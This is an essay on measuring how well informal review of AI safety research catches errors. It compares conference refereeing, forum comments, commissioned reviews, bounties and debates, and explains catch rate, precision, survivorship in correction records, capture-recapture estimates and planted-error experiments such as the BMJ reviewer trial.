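# Measuring Whether Informal Review Catches Errors in AI Safety Research

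## The review mechanisms and what counts as catching an error

AI safety research studies how artificial-intelligence systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. The field mixes mathematics, experiments on language models and conceptual argument about systems that do not exist yet. Researchers publish at machine-learning conferences and on preprint servers, laboratory and non-profit websites, and online forums. Referees review conference papers and advise on whether to accept them, but they usually do not review technical reports or forum posts. Any checking those get comes from commenters, experts asked for a review, contest entrants or an opponent in a debate. All such checking outside journals and conferences is called informal review.

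Later researchers build on these results, so it matters how many mistakes each kind of review finds. Comparing them requires defining what each one involves, what counts as a mistake, and which numbers would measure success.

### Five ways of checking a piece of research

At NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, researchers bid on the submissions they want to read and the organisers assign papers to them. The NeurIPS (2026) timetable gave reviewers four weeks, from 29 May to 25 June. How closely they read is partly up to them. Under the NeurIPS (2026) handbook for the main track, they need not open supplementary material, such as data and code. On the review form, they also rate their confidence from 1 to 5, and choosing any of the three lowest scores, which include "fairly confident", means stating that they did not carefully check the mathematics or other details. For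 papers whose main contribution is a theorem, reviewers should have high confidence in the core arguments but are not expected to verify every line, according to the NeurIPS (2026) reviewing guidelines. Algorithmic Learning Theory, a smaller theory conference, tells authors in its *Submission instructions* that they must include all proofs and that reviewers may not read past page 12.

NeurIPS relies on duty and sanctions to motivate reviewers. Reviewers who are also authors cannot see the reviews of their own papers until they have finished their assignments (or until the last two days of the response period), and gross negligence can get their own submission rejected. The conference publishes the reviews and discussion of accepted papers, but it publishes those of rejected papers only if their authors choose to make them public.

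Paying referees changes their incentive but not the review mechanism. The Alignment Journal, a new venue for mostly theoretical work on aligning AI systems with human values, began inviting selected papers in September 2026. Under its April 2026 plan, reviewers would earn roughly $500 to $2,000 per paper. Each accepted paper would also include a "reviewer abstract", one to three paragraphs in which a reviewer describes the paper's strengths, weaknesses and caveats for readers.

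Nobody appoints the reviewers who leave public comments. Readers choose which work and which passage to comment on, at any time after it is posted, and are motivated by the argument itself and some standing among their peers. When the Alignment Forum, an online forum for technical research, opened in 2018, its founders expected "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review" than a journal or conference could offer, in a statement preserved on the EA Forum. The organisers of the Alignment Journal, who have a rival venue to promote, describe the outcome as very uneven, with a few works attracting deep scrutiny and work outside the most popular often getting no deep expert review. Comments stay next to the work, but an empty thread is hard to interpret because ten experts may have read the post and found nothing, or no expert may have read it. Some checking also happens earlier, in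 comments on private drafts, and leaves no public record.

In a commissioned review, a funder, an author or an organisation asks one or more chosen experts to assess a piece of work, before or after publication, for a fee or as a favour. At least one qualified person therefore reads the work, which is not guaranteed when review depends on comments. The commissioner decides what happens to the review. The Unjournal, which covers economics, policy and other social sciences, funds evaluations of papers and publishes them with ratings and the authors' responses. A funder that wants advice on a grant may publish nothing.

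Contests and bounties offer money for finding errors. In a contest, an organiser offers prizes for the best critiques, entrants choose their targets, and judges rank the entries by a deadline. A bounty pays per error. ERROR, a programme funded by the University of Bern, pays investigators a base rate to examine published psychology papers, plus a bonus that rises with the severity of their findings. The programme selects the papers and judges how severe each finding is. According to Dementia Researcher's *Cash for catching scientific errors*, the bonuses go up to 2,500 francs, while authors receive 250 francs for cooperating and another 250 if the investigator finds minor errors or none. Authors agree to the examination beforehand and commit to act on its recommendations. An open invitation without payment can draw very few reports. Arslan, in *Bug Bounty Program*, recalls that an anonymous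 form for reporting errors brought in only one submission, though it was a good one.

In a debate, two people (or, in some experiments, two AI systems) argue opposite sides of a claim before a judge or an audience. Each side tries to win by looking for the weakest step in the other's case, which gives it a reason to find errors but also to exaggerate them. The debaters focus on what they dispute, so a mistake they share can go unnoticed. A debate produces a transcript and sometimes a verdict, but the verdict is about the claim and may not settle whether any particular step was wrong.

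### Errors, and disagreements that are not errors

An error here is a statement, calculation, proof step, piece of code or inference that is wrong by a standard its authors accept. *Development of a checklist to detect errors in meta-analyses in systematic reviews* adopts a similar definition from Brown and colleagues, under which an error is "demonstrably and unequivocally incorrect from a logical or epistemological point of view". The checklist's developers include only errors that a trained analyst should have known to avoid, and concede that deciding this takes some judgement.

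Suppose researchers test a monitor, a program that watches an AI agent for signs of sabotage, and report that the monitor caught 45 of 60 staged attempts, "or 85%". This is an error, because the correct figure is 75% and the researchers would agree as soon as somebody pointed it out. Now suppose a reviewer objects that 60 attempts staged by the researchers reveal little about what a real saboteur would do, and that the project was a poor use of a year. The researchers have heard this before and think staged attempts are the best evidence available. The reviewer may well be right, but this is a disagreement of judgement and should not be counted as an error, because no standard that both sides accept settles it.

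The same invented paper could contain errors of six kinds.

| Kind of error | How it might occur in the paper on the monitor |
|---|---|
| Proof gap | A theorem limits how often the monitor misses any attack, but one step holds only for attacks that are independent of each other |
| Coding or data mistake | The script that tallies results counts twelve attempts twice |
| Statistical mistake | The authors take ten readings from each of 60 attempts and analyse them as 600 independent observations |
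| Unsupported inference | The tests involve one agent, and the abstract draws a conclusion about agents in general |
| Omitted information | The authors dropped the attempts that the monitor could not process, and do not mention it |
| Misdescribed source | The paper cites an earlier study as showing that monitors are reliable, when that study found the opposite |

These kinds of error differ in what a reviewer must do to find them. Coding and data mistakes are in files that a reviewer who reads only the paper won't see. Such mistakes can be serious enough to lead to retraction. *Opening the black box of article retractions* surveyed researchers whose papers had been retracted over data-management errors, and they most often named incorrect processing or analysis of data, followed by data coding errors. To find a misdescribed source, the reviewer has to open the cited work. An omission is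 hard to spot because there is no wrong sentence to find. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) deliberately created some omissions, for example by deleting the sentence that explained how a psychology paper calculated its key measure. The only errors that every AI reviewer missed in that test were omissions. Unsupported inference is the kind closest to disagreement. It counts as an error when the stated evidence plainly cannot support the stated conclusion, but not when people differ over how much evidence is enough.

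Errors also differ in severity, and the most important test is whether correcting the error changes the main conclusion. Suppose the paper that reported 85% instead of 75% has as its main conclusion that the new monitor beats an older one. If the older monitor caught 70%, the conclusion still holds after the correction, but if it caught 80%, the conclusion reverses. The arithmetic error is the same in both cases, so a reviewer cannot grade its severity without working out what depends on it.

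Studies of error detection do not all use this test. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, looked for objective mistakes in published AI papers and called a mistake substantive if it could change some results, alter their interpretation or confuse a typical reader in a non-obvious way. This broader definition covered a paper that overstated the size of a dataset a hundredfold, because readers could be misled. Graders disagreed even with a written definition. Among 263 confirmed mistakes, the AI checker marked 76 as substantive and human reviewers marked 86, and they agreed on 62 of the 100 that at least one of them marked. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, graded the errors they inserted into papers as subtle, clear or blatant. Their scale for citations runs from a slightly misquoted value to a reversed conclusion, and their scale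 for general issues starts at a typo. These grades mostly describe how obvious an error is, and an obvious error may be harmless. ERROR ties severity to money, with the largest bonuses for errors that lead to a major correction notice or a retraction. Figures for "severe" errors from these projects are therefore not interchangeable.

### Measuring a catch

Two ratios describe a reviewer's accuracy. The catch rate, which the machine-learning literature calls recall, is the share of the errors present in a work that the reviewer reports. Precision is the share of reported errors that turn out to be real. Suppose a paper has 10 errors and a reviewer makes 8 reports, of which 5 are real and concern 5 different errors:

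- catch rate = 5 ÷ 10 = 50%
- precision = 5 ÷ 8 = 62.5%

The reviewer missed five errors and raised three false alarms.

A reviewer can easily raise one of these numbers by letting the other fall. In a paper with ten errors, a reviewer who reports only the most obvious one has a precision of 100% but a catch rate of 10%. A reviewer who flags 60 passages and finds 9 of the errors has a catch rate of 90% but a precision of 15%, and the authors must check 51 false alarms. The catch rate also doesn't account for severity. If two of the ten errors overturn the paper's conclusion, a reviewer with a catch rate of 50% may have found both or neither, so a useful study reports the catch rate for those errors separately from the rest.

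Computing precision requires checking each report, while computing a catch rate requires knowing every error in the paper, including those no reviewer found. Nobody has that knowledge for a real paper, so experimenters plant errors, inserting them on purpose so that they know at least some of the errors present. Litvak could measure a catch rate this way but had no figure for precision. The original papers had uncatalogued flaws of their own, so a comment that matched no planted error might have been a false alarm or a real discovery. Bianchi and colleagues had people check the reports on one set of published papers to get precision, and planted errors in five other papers to get the catch rate. Zubeldia and colleagues also ran their AI reviewers on unaltered copies of the papers, then judged whether the complaints about those copies were valid.

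Time to detection is the interval between a work's release and the first report of the error. A mechanism that finds errors within a month is much more useful than one with the same catch rate that finds them after three years of follow-up work. Unlike referees and contest entrants, commenters have no deadline, so they may report an error before anyone else or years late. The founders of ERROR complain that science's existing safeguards often catch errors only long after they have spread through the literature.

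Cost per real error is the total spent on a review divided by the number of real errors it found. Litvak paid about $50 per paper for Refine.ink, a commercial AI review service. It caught 57 planted errors in ten papers, at about $8.77 per error, while the best general-purpose model cost about four cents per error. These figures exclude the labour of sorting good reports from bad. The Alignment Journal plan would pay a human reviewer $600 for a standard review of a 20-page paper, delivered within three weeks. If that reviewer finds the five real errors from the example above, the cost is $120 per error. If the authors also spend $100 worth of time dismissing each of the three false alarms, the cost rises to $180 per error. Low precision therefore adds to the cost even when the reviewer is unpaid, because the authors still spend time on false alarms.

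Finally, the authors have to accept the report of an error and make a corrected version available to readers. Forum authors can edit a post the same day, but nobody can require them to. NeurIPS authors may not revise their papers during the response period. Under the NeurIPS handbook, they are expected to update an accepted paper in light of the reviews, but after the conference they can make only minor changes, and only for a short time. Rejected authors can submit the paper elsewhere with the error still in it. At the Alignment Journal, the published article is a permanent version of record, so it is important to make corrections before publication. Readers can be warned in the reviewer abstract about any weakness that remains.

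### The other jobs of a reviewer

Referees also help select which papers to publish. NeurIPS reviewers score a paper for quality, clarity, significance and originality, and technical soundness is only part of quality. The Alignment Journal requires correctness, insight and value. To meet the value requirement, a paper should be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now, so a paper with no errors can still fail. The journal's editors also decline some kinds of work without review, including most benchmark papers, and those authors learn nothing from the journal about their errors.

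Reading to select papers affects how carefully reviewers look for errors. A referee who finds a fatal flaw early can recommend rejection and stop there, leaving later errors unreported. One who finds the topic unimportant may never check the proofs. The founders of ERROR even argue that mechanisms such as peer review are "not purposely designed to catch errors". Similarly, a commissioned reviewer who is asked whether a line of research deserves money or attention might spend most of the paid time on that question, answer it well, and overlook a wrong sign in an appendix. That review would rank near the bottom by errors caught, although the commissioner got the advice it paid for.

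## Why the public record of corrections misleads

Catch rates are hard to measure on real papers, but counts of public corrections are a poor substitute. An error becomes a recorded correction only if somebody finds and reports it, the author accepts it, and the exchange leaves a public trace such as an edit, an erratum or a reply. The share of catches that become recorded corrections ranges from almost none to most, depending on the review mechanism. Survivorship, the distortion that comes from studying only the errors that reached the public record, can therefore be large enough that a forum has more recorded corrections than a conference but a lower catch rate.

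### Five steps from an error to a recorded correction

Five things must happen before an error enters the record. Somebody competent reads the part of the work that contains it, notices the error and reports it. The author then accepts the report, and a trace of the correction stays public. The chance of all five happening is the product of the chances of each step, given that the earlier steps have happened:

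P(recorded) = P(read) × P(noticed) × P(reported) × P(accepted) × P(trace remains)

Even fairly reliable steps multiply to a small number. If each one succeeds 70% of the time, only 17% of errors reach the record.

Multiplying the first three factors gives the catch rate, and multiplying the last two gives the share of catches that leave a trace. Suppose commenters check one set of papers and confidential referees check another, and each set contains 100 serious errors. The percentages in this example are invented.

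| | Comments | Confidential refereeing |
|---|---|---|
| Serious errors present | 100 | 100 |
| Catch rate | 20% | 40% |
| Errors caught | 20 | 40 |
| Share of catches that leave a public trace | 80% | 5% |
| Recorded corrections | 16 | 2 |

The referees caught twice as many errors as the commenters, but the commenters have eight times as many recorded corrections. Better refereeing could not close this gap, because even if the referees caught all 100 errors, only five corrections would be recorded.

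If we knew each mechanism's trace share, the fraction of its catches that leave a public record, we could divide its recorded corrections by that share to get its total catches. This gives 16 ÷ 0.8 = 20 catches for the commenters and 2 ÷ 0.05 = 40 for the referees. But when a share is small, a slight error in it changes the result a lot. If the referees' true share were 10% instead of 5%, their two recorded corrections would imply 20 catches, the same number as the commenters.

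The share of caught errors that leave a public trace also varies between venues that use the same mechanism. When a referee finds an error in a paper that NeurIPS accepts, the published reviews can show it, but a journal with confidential reviews would leave no such record. A forum author who quietly edits a post after a private message also leaves no trace, even though forums look more open than peer review.

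Survivorship also affects which kinds of error appear in the record. Authors have no grounds to dispute an arithmetic slip, so they accept nearly every report of one. If someone points out that an abstract claims more than the experiment supports, the author can reply that the wording was reasonable, and the thread may end there. A record full of arithmetic slips could therefore come from reviewers who found many unsupported inferences but couldn't get authors to concede them.

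### How often criticism leads to a correction

Researchers in other sciences, mostly medicine, biology and psychology, have measured some of these steps. Their figures do not transfer directly to AI safety, where much of the work appears on websites that authors can edit themselves, but they show how many errors can go missing from a record and at which steps.

Confidential refereeing leaves little trace in the published paper. *Peer reviewers equally critique theory, method, and writing* found that, leaving praise aside, authors changed the manuscript in response to 1,080 of the referees' comments, or 81.8%. They acted on all 28 comments about statistical reporting, but on only about half of the 31 that identified problems with the methodology. Many of the other comments asked for clearer wording or fuller explanation, so 81.8% is not the share of reported errors that authors corrected.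 But because authors made these changes before publication, someone who reads only the finished paper cannot tell a mistake that a referee caught from one that the authors never made.

Public comments are easy to see, but most papers get none. Carneiro, da Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Characterization of Comments About bioRxiv and medRxiv Preprints*, studied comments on two servers where biologists and medical researchers post papers before journal publication. Of 52,736 preprints from 2020, 7.3% had received a comment by the end of March 2021. The median comment was 43 words long. Among 1,125 comments by outsiders on a preprint's content, 62% contained a criticism, correction or suggestion, but only 8.7% openly questioned a conclusion and about 1% supplied new data. Reviews from organised efforts, such as journal clubs and a group of immunologists who reviewed preprints together, had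 a median of 426 words, and 74 of the 75 contained a criticism, correction or suggestion. Informal review on these servers may therefore fail most often at the first step, getting a competent person to read the paper closely.

A journal decides whether criticism of a paper it published appears beside that paper. *Post-publication critique at top-ranked journals across scientific disciplines* (Hardwicke, Thibault and colleagues, 2022) checked the policies of 330 leading journals and found that 207 accepted letters, commentaries or online comments about their papers. Only 2 of the 15 mathematics journals did. Among journals that set limits, the median limits were 1,000 words and 12 weeks after publication, and the strictest were 175 words and two weeks. A reader who took three months to find an error would miss at least half of these deadlines. In a sample of 2,066 articles published in 2018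 by journals that accepted critiques, 39 (1.9%) had a critique linked from the article's web page. Half of the 58 critiques were behind a paywall.

Journals' decisions can distort a comparison, as in the invented example. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked every clinical trial that five medical journals published over six weeks in 2015. Researchers are supposed to declare before a trial which outcomes they will measure, so that they cannot pick the flattering ones afterwards. The team compared each published report with the trial's protocol or registry entry, and sent the journal a letter whenever the outcomes differed without explanation. All the letters met the journals' deadlines.

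| Journal | Trials checked | Trials needing a correction letter | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| *Journal of the American Medical Association* | 13 | 11 | 0 |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| *British Medical Journal* | 3 | 2 | 2 |

*The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* each had 20 misreported trials, but someone counting published letters would find 16 in the first and none in the second. The same people checked both journals by the same method, so the whole difference arose after they had found the errors. *The Lancet* also took 150 days on average to publish a letter.

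Some editors disputed that these were errors. Editors at the *New England Journal of Medicine* replied that they used their judgement about which outcomes to report, and those at *Annals* suggested that switching outcomes was acceptable if it did not affect the main results. But all five journals had endorsed the reporting guideline that the team applied, and the letters reported only discrepancies with it. The team learned of two coding mistakes of its own among the 756 discrepancies, so false alarms can hardly explain the rejections.

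Once a criticism is public, the authors decide whether to answer it and whether to concede. Gøtzsche and colleagues studied the online responses to 350 papers in the *British Medical Journal*. Readers had raised a substantive criticism, one that could invalidate the research or make it less reliable, against 105 of the papers. Authors replied to 47 of these (45%), and were no more likely to reply when the criticism was severe. Schriger and Altman (2010), discussing the study in *Inadequate post-publication review of medical research*, wrote that this reluctance to respond fitted the few earlier studies. The critics also thought much less of the replies than the journal's editors did, so people disagree even about whether an author has dealt with a problem.

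Authors replied more often in the sample that Hardwicke and colleagues collected, to 44 of the 58 critiques. In 41 of those replies they maintained that their core claims were unchanged, and only two critiques led to a published correction. Authors were not necessarily wrong to dismiss the other 56. Most of the critiques concerned interpretation, where many objections are disagreements of judgement, and the team did not assess whether the replies were justified. But even if every reply was fair, the record would contain only two corrections, and readers could not tell from it how many of the other critiques were right.

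Complaints made outside journals fare only a little better. *How do journals deal with problematic articles* (Ortega and Delgado-Quirós, 2023) examined PubPeer, a website where anyone can comment on published papers, often anonymously. It identified 14,290 papers whose comments alleged an honest error, a methodological flaw, publishing fraud or manipulation. Journals had issued a correction, an expression of concern or a retraction for 21.5% of them, and for 21.1% of those with alleged honest errors. The totals behind these percentages are unreliable, because a program sorted the papers by keywords in the comments and nobody checked whether each complaint was right. According to the Brazilian magazine Pesquisa FAPESP, Ortega and Delgado-Quirós warn that some complaints may be unfounded and that journals do not announce the investigations they drop.

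Whether a journal publishes a notice depends heavily on who reports the problem. Ortega and Delgado-Quirós summarise two earlier studies of papers already identified as fraudulent, in which journals had published notices on 73% and 83% of the papers. In another study, of anonymous complaints on a specialised blog, the share was 23%. Informal reviewers of AI safety research, like the blog's complainants, usually have no institution behind them to make an author respond.

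Some errors are never reported because only the authors know about them. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (Rohrer, Tierney et al., 2021) surveyed 316 researchers, many of them psychologists. Of these, 44% had lost confidence in at least one of their own published findings, and only 17% of the cases they described were on the public record. Those who had stayed silent most often said that they were not sure enough (68%) or that the finding had attracted too little attention to need a statement (46%). A third worried about hurting their co-authors' feelings. The respondents volunteered through mailing lists and social media, so the percentages may not hold for researchers in general, and a researcher can lose confidence in a finding without discovering an error in it.

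In another case from the same project, Jones and DeBruine had reported that women preferred more attractive make-up when their testosterone was high. A colleague who wanted to use the paper's public data and code in a statistics workshop noticed that the main analysis did not allow the effects to vary between participants, which makes false positives more likely. The authors spent a couple of days checking, found that the key effect was no longer statistically significant, and asked the journal to retract the paper. The catch depended on open data, a reader with an unrelated reason to study the code, and authors who acted at once. Because the colleague raised the problem in a private message, the case would fit neither category if a researcher sorted retractions into those due to referees and those due to public comments.

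### Catches that somebody else would have made

Even a complete list of catches would not show how much each mechanism contributes. If a commenter reports an error on Monday that a referee would have reported on Friday, removing the commenter would delay the report by only four days. A counterfactual catch is an error that one mechanism found and that would otherwise have been found later or never. The mechanism deserves full credit only if nobody else would ever have found the error.

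Suppose a preprint has ten errors. Commenters working alone would find four, referees working alone would find six, and three errors would be on both lists. The comments come first, and the authors fix all four errors. The referees then find three of the remaining six.

| | Comments | Refereeing |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the mechanism would find alone | 4 | 6 |
| Catches when comments come first | 4 | 3 |
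| Errors that would remain undetected without it | 1 | 3 |

The comments caught four errors and the referees caught three, so a count of catches favors the comments. But the referees alone would have found six of the seven errors. Without the comments, one more error would have survived, compared with three more without the referees. The count credits the referees with only half the errors they would have found alone, because the comments caught the other three.

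*Analysis of single comments left for bioRxiv preprints till September 2019* found that comments pointing out an issue with a preprint came a median of 18 days after posting. Journal publication takes much longer. Of the commented preprints from 2020 that Carneiro and colleagues sampled, 29% had appeared in a journal by late October 2021. Commenters therefore often have the first chance to report errors, including the obvious ones that almost any later reviewer would have found.

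The three shared catches still have value because they came sooner, and catching an error early may matter more than catching a harder one late. To credit a mechanism properly, one would have to record when each error was found and estimate when it would have been found without that mechanism.

A paper may also go online only after refereeing, in which case every error that commenters find is one the referees missed or failed to get fixed. Far more of the same commenters' comments would then catch errors that would otherwise have survived. The number of readers matters too. In a widely read post, a second reader may spot the same mistake within an hour of the first, but the one person who checks the appendix of an obscure technical report may be the only person who ever does. Public corrections probably cluster on widely read work, where someone else is most likely to have caught the error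 anyway.

Researchers can find out which errors each reviewer would have caught by giving two reviewers the same version of a paper, keeping them from seeing each other's reports, and comparing the errors they list. Errors on only one list show what that reviewer adds. The overlap between the lists can also be used to estimate how many errors both reviewers missed.

### Estimating the errors that nobody found

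Biologists developed this method, capture-recapture, to count animals. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2013) traces it to Petersen, who estimated the number of fish migrating into a Danish fjord in 1896, and to Lincoln, who independently used it on waterfowl in 1930. A biologist catches some animals, marks them, releases them and later catches a second batch. If many animals in the second batch carry marks, the first catch must have included a large part of the population. In 1992, Eick and colleagues applied the idea to software inspections, in which teams check documents for defects before anyone writes the code. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004) reviews the work that followed. An estimate of the remaining defects helps a team decide whether to inspect a document again.

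For two reviewers of a paper, let N be the unknown number of errors, n1 and n2 the numbers that the first and second reviewer find, and m the number that both find. The first reviewer's list works as a test for the second, rather like a set of planted errors:

1. The second reviewer found m of the n1 errors on the first reviewer's list, a catch rate of m ÷ n1 on those errors.
2. The second reviewer's catch rate on the whole paper is n2 ÷ N.
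3. If the errors on the first reviewer's list are no easier or harder for the second reviewer than the rest, the two rates should be about equal, so n2 ÷ N = m ÷ n1.
4. Solving for N gives **N = n1 × n2 ÷ m**.

Suppose the first reviewer finds 12 errors, the second finds 9, and 6 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the errors the first one found, so the second reviewer's 9 errors are presumably about half of all the errors, which gives an estimated total of 12 × 9 ÷ 6 = 18. The two lists contain 12 + 9 − 6 = 15 different errors, so an estimated 3 remain. The formula works even if the reviewers are not equally good. Here the first caught an estimated 67% of the errors and the second 50%.

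With small numbers the simple formula can be well off, and in 1951 Chapman proposed a correction that adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end:

N = (n1 + 1) × (n2 + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1 = 13 × 10 ÷ 7 − 1 ≈ 17.6

Chapman's corrected estimate leaves 2.6 errors undiscovered instead of 3. Webster and Kemp argue that it is often too low. They average all the totals consistent with the finds, weighting each by its probability. If every possible total was equally likely given the two reviewers' counts, before anyone looked at the overlap, their formula for the average number missed is (n1 − m + 1) × (n2 − m + 1) ÷ (m − 2). In the example, this gives 7 × 4 ÷ 4 = 7 errors missed, more than twice the simple estimate. The average is higher because the number missed cannot fall below zero but could be very large. Different assumptions about how the reviewers searched would change the figure.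 Its standard deviation is also about 7, so a paper with 15 known errors might easily have none left or a dozen.

The estimate also depends on deciding when two reviewers have reported the same error. One may write that a theorem needs independent attacks, while the other writes that a later inequality fails. If the person comparing the lists counts these as two errors, m falls from 6 to 5 and the estimated number of missed errors rises from 3 to 5.6. If that person instead counts reports of two different errors as one, m rises to 7 and the estimate drops to 1.4.

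Gadrich and Katriel (2017), in *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection*, infer how much two inspectors' findings overlap without matching individual defects. They use only the number of defects that each inspector reports on each of many items, and estimate the overlap from how closely the two sets of counts rise and fall together. In a simulation with a true average of 10 defects per item, estimates from 100 items averaged 10.5, with a standard deviation of about 2.5. Gadrich and Katriel assume that items differ in their number of defects only by chance. Research papers also differ for other reasons, such as their length and how careful their authors were. These differences would make two reviewers' counts rise and fall together more than they would by chance, so the estimated number of defects would be too low.

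False alarms instead make the estimate too high. Two reviewers rarely report the same false alarm, so these reports raise n1 and n2 without raising m. If each reviewer in the example added three mistaken reports and nobody removed them, the formula would give 15 × 12 ÷ 6 = 30 errors instead of 18. Someone therefore has to check every report before doing the calculation.

### When some errors are harder to find

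The third step of the derivation fails when errors differ in difficulty, as they do in any real paper. Suppose a paper has 10 easy errors, each of which a reviewer has a 90% chance of finding, and 20 hard ones with a 10% chance each. Two reviewers work independently. On average they find:

| | Easy errors | Hard errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Found by each reviewer | 9 | 2 | 11 |
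| Found by both | 8.1 | 0.2 | 8.3 |
| Found by at least one | 9.9 | 3.8 | 13.7 |
| Estimate from the formula | 10 | 20 | 14.6 |

For all errors together, the formula gives 11 × 11 ÷ 8.3, or about 15, but the paper has 30. The formula implies that about one error remains undiscovered, when 16 do. Almost every error on the first reviewer's list is easy, so the second reviewer catches 75% of the errors on that list but only 37% of all the errors in the paper.

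The formula is exactly right when applied to each group separately, but sorting the errors by difficulty first seldom works. There is an 82% chance that the two reviewers find no hard errors in common, and without any overlap the formula cannot estimate the number of hard errors.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) tested several versions of the method on actual inspections of software requirements documents. Some versions let inspectors differ in ability, some let defects differ in difficulty, and some allowed both. Overall, the estimates were too low, and none of the versions was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. The paper recommended the jackknife, an estimator that allows for differences in difficulty by giving weight to the defects that few inspectors found.

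The simplest jackknife estimate for k reviewers is the number of known errors plus (k − 1) ÷ k times the number that exactly one reviewer found. If only one reviewer found many of the errors, there are probably more that nobody found. For the paper with 30 errors, the estimate would be about 16 with two reviewers and about 21 with four equally skilled reviewers. The higher estimate is still about nine errors too low, and few AI safety papers get four separate expert reviews. The shortfall is more serious if the hard errors are also the ones that overturn a conclusion.

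### Why the method fails on comment threads

Capture-recapture requires reviewers to search independently. A comment thread has several reviewers and a public list of finds, but commenters read each other's comments, which can bias the estimate of total errors in either direction.

A commenter who sees that somebody has already reported an error usually has no reason to report it again. Suppose the reviewers who found 12 and 9 errors had commented in the same thread. The second would have posted only the 3 new ones, making n2 = 3 and m = 0, and the record would not show that both had found the other 6. An earlier comment can also draw the second reader's attention to a weak passage. If that reader then confirms two more of the first reader's errors, the counts become 12, 11 and 8, the estimate falls from 18 to 16.5, and the paper looks more thoroughly checked than it is. Reviewers who have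 no contact can also find the same errors, for example because they had the same training or, for AI reviewers, because their models are similar, and this lowers the estimate too.

Authors make the problem worse by correcting their posts while the discussion continues, so later readers see a text with fewer errors. Gadrich and Katriel mention a related approach from industry, serial inspection, in which somebody removes the defects the first inspector finds before the second starts. A simple version assumes both inspectors have the same catch rate. If the first finds 12 errors and the second finds 3 among those left, the number of finds has dropped by three quarters, which implies a catch rate of 75% and a total of 12 ÷ 0.75 = 16 errors. But commenters vary in expertise and effort. If the second person only skimmed the post, the small number of new finds is weak evidence of how many errors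 remain.

Two experts who review the same paper separately and submit their reports before seeing each other's come much closer to meeting the method's requirements. Some commissioned reviews work this way. When several people assess the same work, as in the 2016 reviews of papers by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI alignment, one can at least look for overlap between their reviews.

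If the reviewers find no errors in common, m is zero and the formula divides by zero. As m shrinks towards zero, the estimate grows without limit, which makes no sense for a paper of finite length. Chapman's version still gives an estimate when m is zero. For reviewers who find 12 and 9 errors with none in common, it is 13 × 10 − 1 = 129. The formula Webster and Kemp derived for the average applies only when the reviewers have at least three errors in common.

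Two reviewers could find no errors in common because the paper is full of errors or because they divided the work. If one checks the proofs and the other checks the code, their finds won't overlap even if each catches everything in their half, and an estimate of 129 errors would then reflect only how they split the work. The estimate can also be too low. If the second reviewer's 9 errors are all among the first reviewer's 12, the simple formula gives a total of 12, which implies that no errors remain to be found, even if both reviewers skipped the same appendix.

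## Experiments with planted errors

An experiment with planted errors largely avoids the need to estimate how many errors a paper contains, as capture-recapture must. The experimenter adds errors to a paper, sends it to reviewers who do not know what those errors are, and has scorers compare each report with the list of planted errors. The scorers should not know who wrote a report or which group the reviewer belonged to. Otherwise they might give credit for a vague complaint when it comes from someone they expect to do well.

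The largest experiment of this kind with human referees was done in medicine. In 2025 and 2026, several teams ran similar tests on AI reviewers, which can read hundreds of altered papers cheaply.

### The *British Medical Journal* trial

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, tested whether training would help reviewers at the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ). They disguised three published papers, each reporting a randomised trial of a way of organising clinical work, by removing the authors' names and changing the titles and locations. They inserted nine major and five minor methodological errors into each paper. About half of the reviewers they approached agreed to take part, and 607 entered the trial. Reviewers had three weeks per paper and were unpaid. They knew the papers were part of a study, but not what the errors were.

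After everyone had reviewed the first paper, one group attended a day-long workshop, a second received a self-teaching package and a third got no training. The second paper followed two to three months later, and the third about six months after that. Two researchers, who did not know who had written each report or which group the reviewer was in, counted the major errors it identified. Their counts agreed closely.

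In the fuller analysis, *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper (29%), 2.71 in the second (30%) and 3.0 in the third (33%). *Keep calm and carry on* reports that between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper, so chance cannot explain such low averages. Individual reviewers varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.9 errors on the first paper. The later averages may be slightly inflated, because reviewers who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer errors in it (an average of 2.11) than those who continued (2.67).

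Training helped a little, and the benefit faded.

| Group | Major errors found in second paper | Major errors found in third paper |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.13 | 2.71 |
| Workshop | 2.96 | 3.18 |
| Self-teaching package | 3.14 | 3.37 |

On the second paper, trained reviewers found almost one more major error than untrained ones. On the third, the gap was smaller and no longer statistically significant after adjusting for first-paper scores and multiple comparisons. Even the best group missed more than five of the nine errors on average. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, examined ten studies of reviewer training and also concluded that training may slightly improve error detection.

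Reviewers found biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments, more often than any other error in all three papers. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection reported it. They probably did better on this error because reviewers learn to look for it in any trial. The 2008 analysis warns editors that reviewers are particularly likely to miss errors about a study's context.

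Two earlier experiments gave similar results. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* recounts one in which Baxt and colleagues (1998) sent reviewers a fictitious manuscript with deliberate errors, and 68% of them did not realise that its results failed to support its conclusions. AI safety papers can easily contain this kind of unsupported inference. In the other experiment, BMJ editors inserted eight errors into one paper. A few reviewers found four or five, more found one or two, and many found none.

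### Reviewers who stop early

Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, was one of the 300 reviewers who received the paper with eight errors, and did not know it was an experiment. In a letter to *Times Higher Education*, Greenhalgh recalled telling the editors that the paper was unpublishable, listing three fatal flaws and offering a fuller list, which they never requested. Greenhalgh was sure that many other reviewers had done much the same. If so, the scores count only the errors that reviewers wrote down, which could be far fewer than they noticed.

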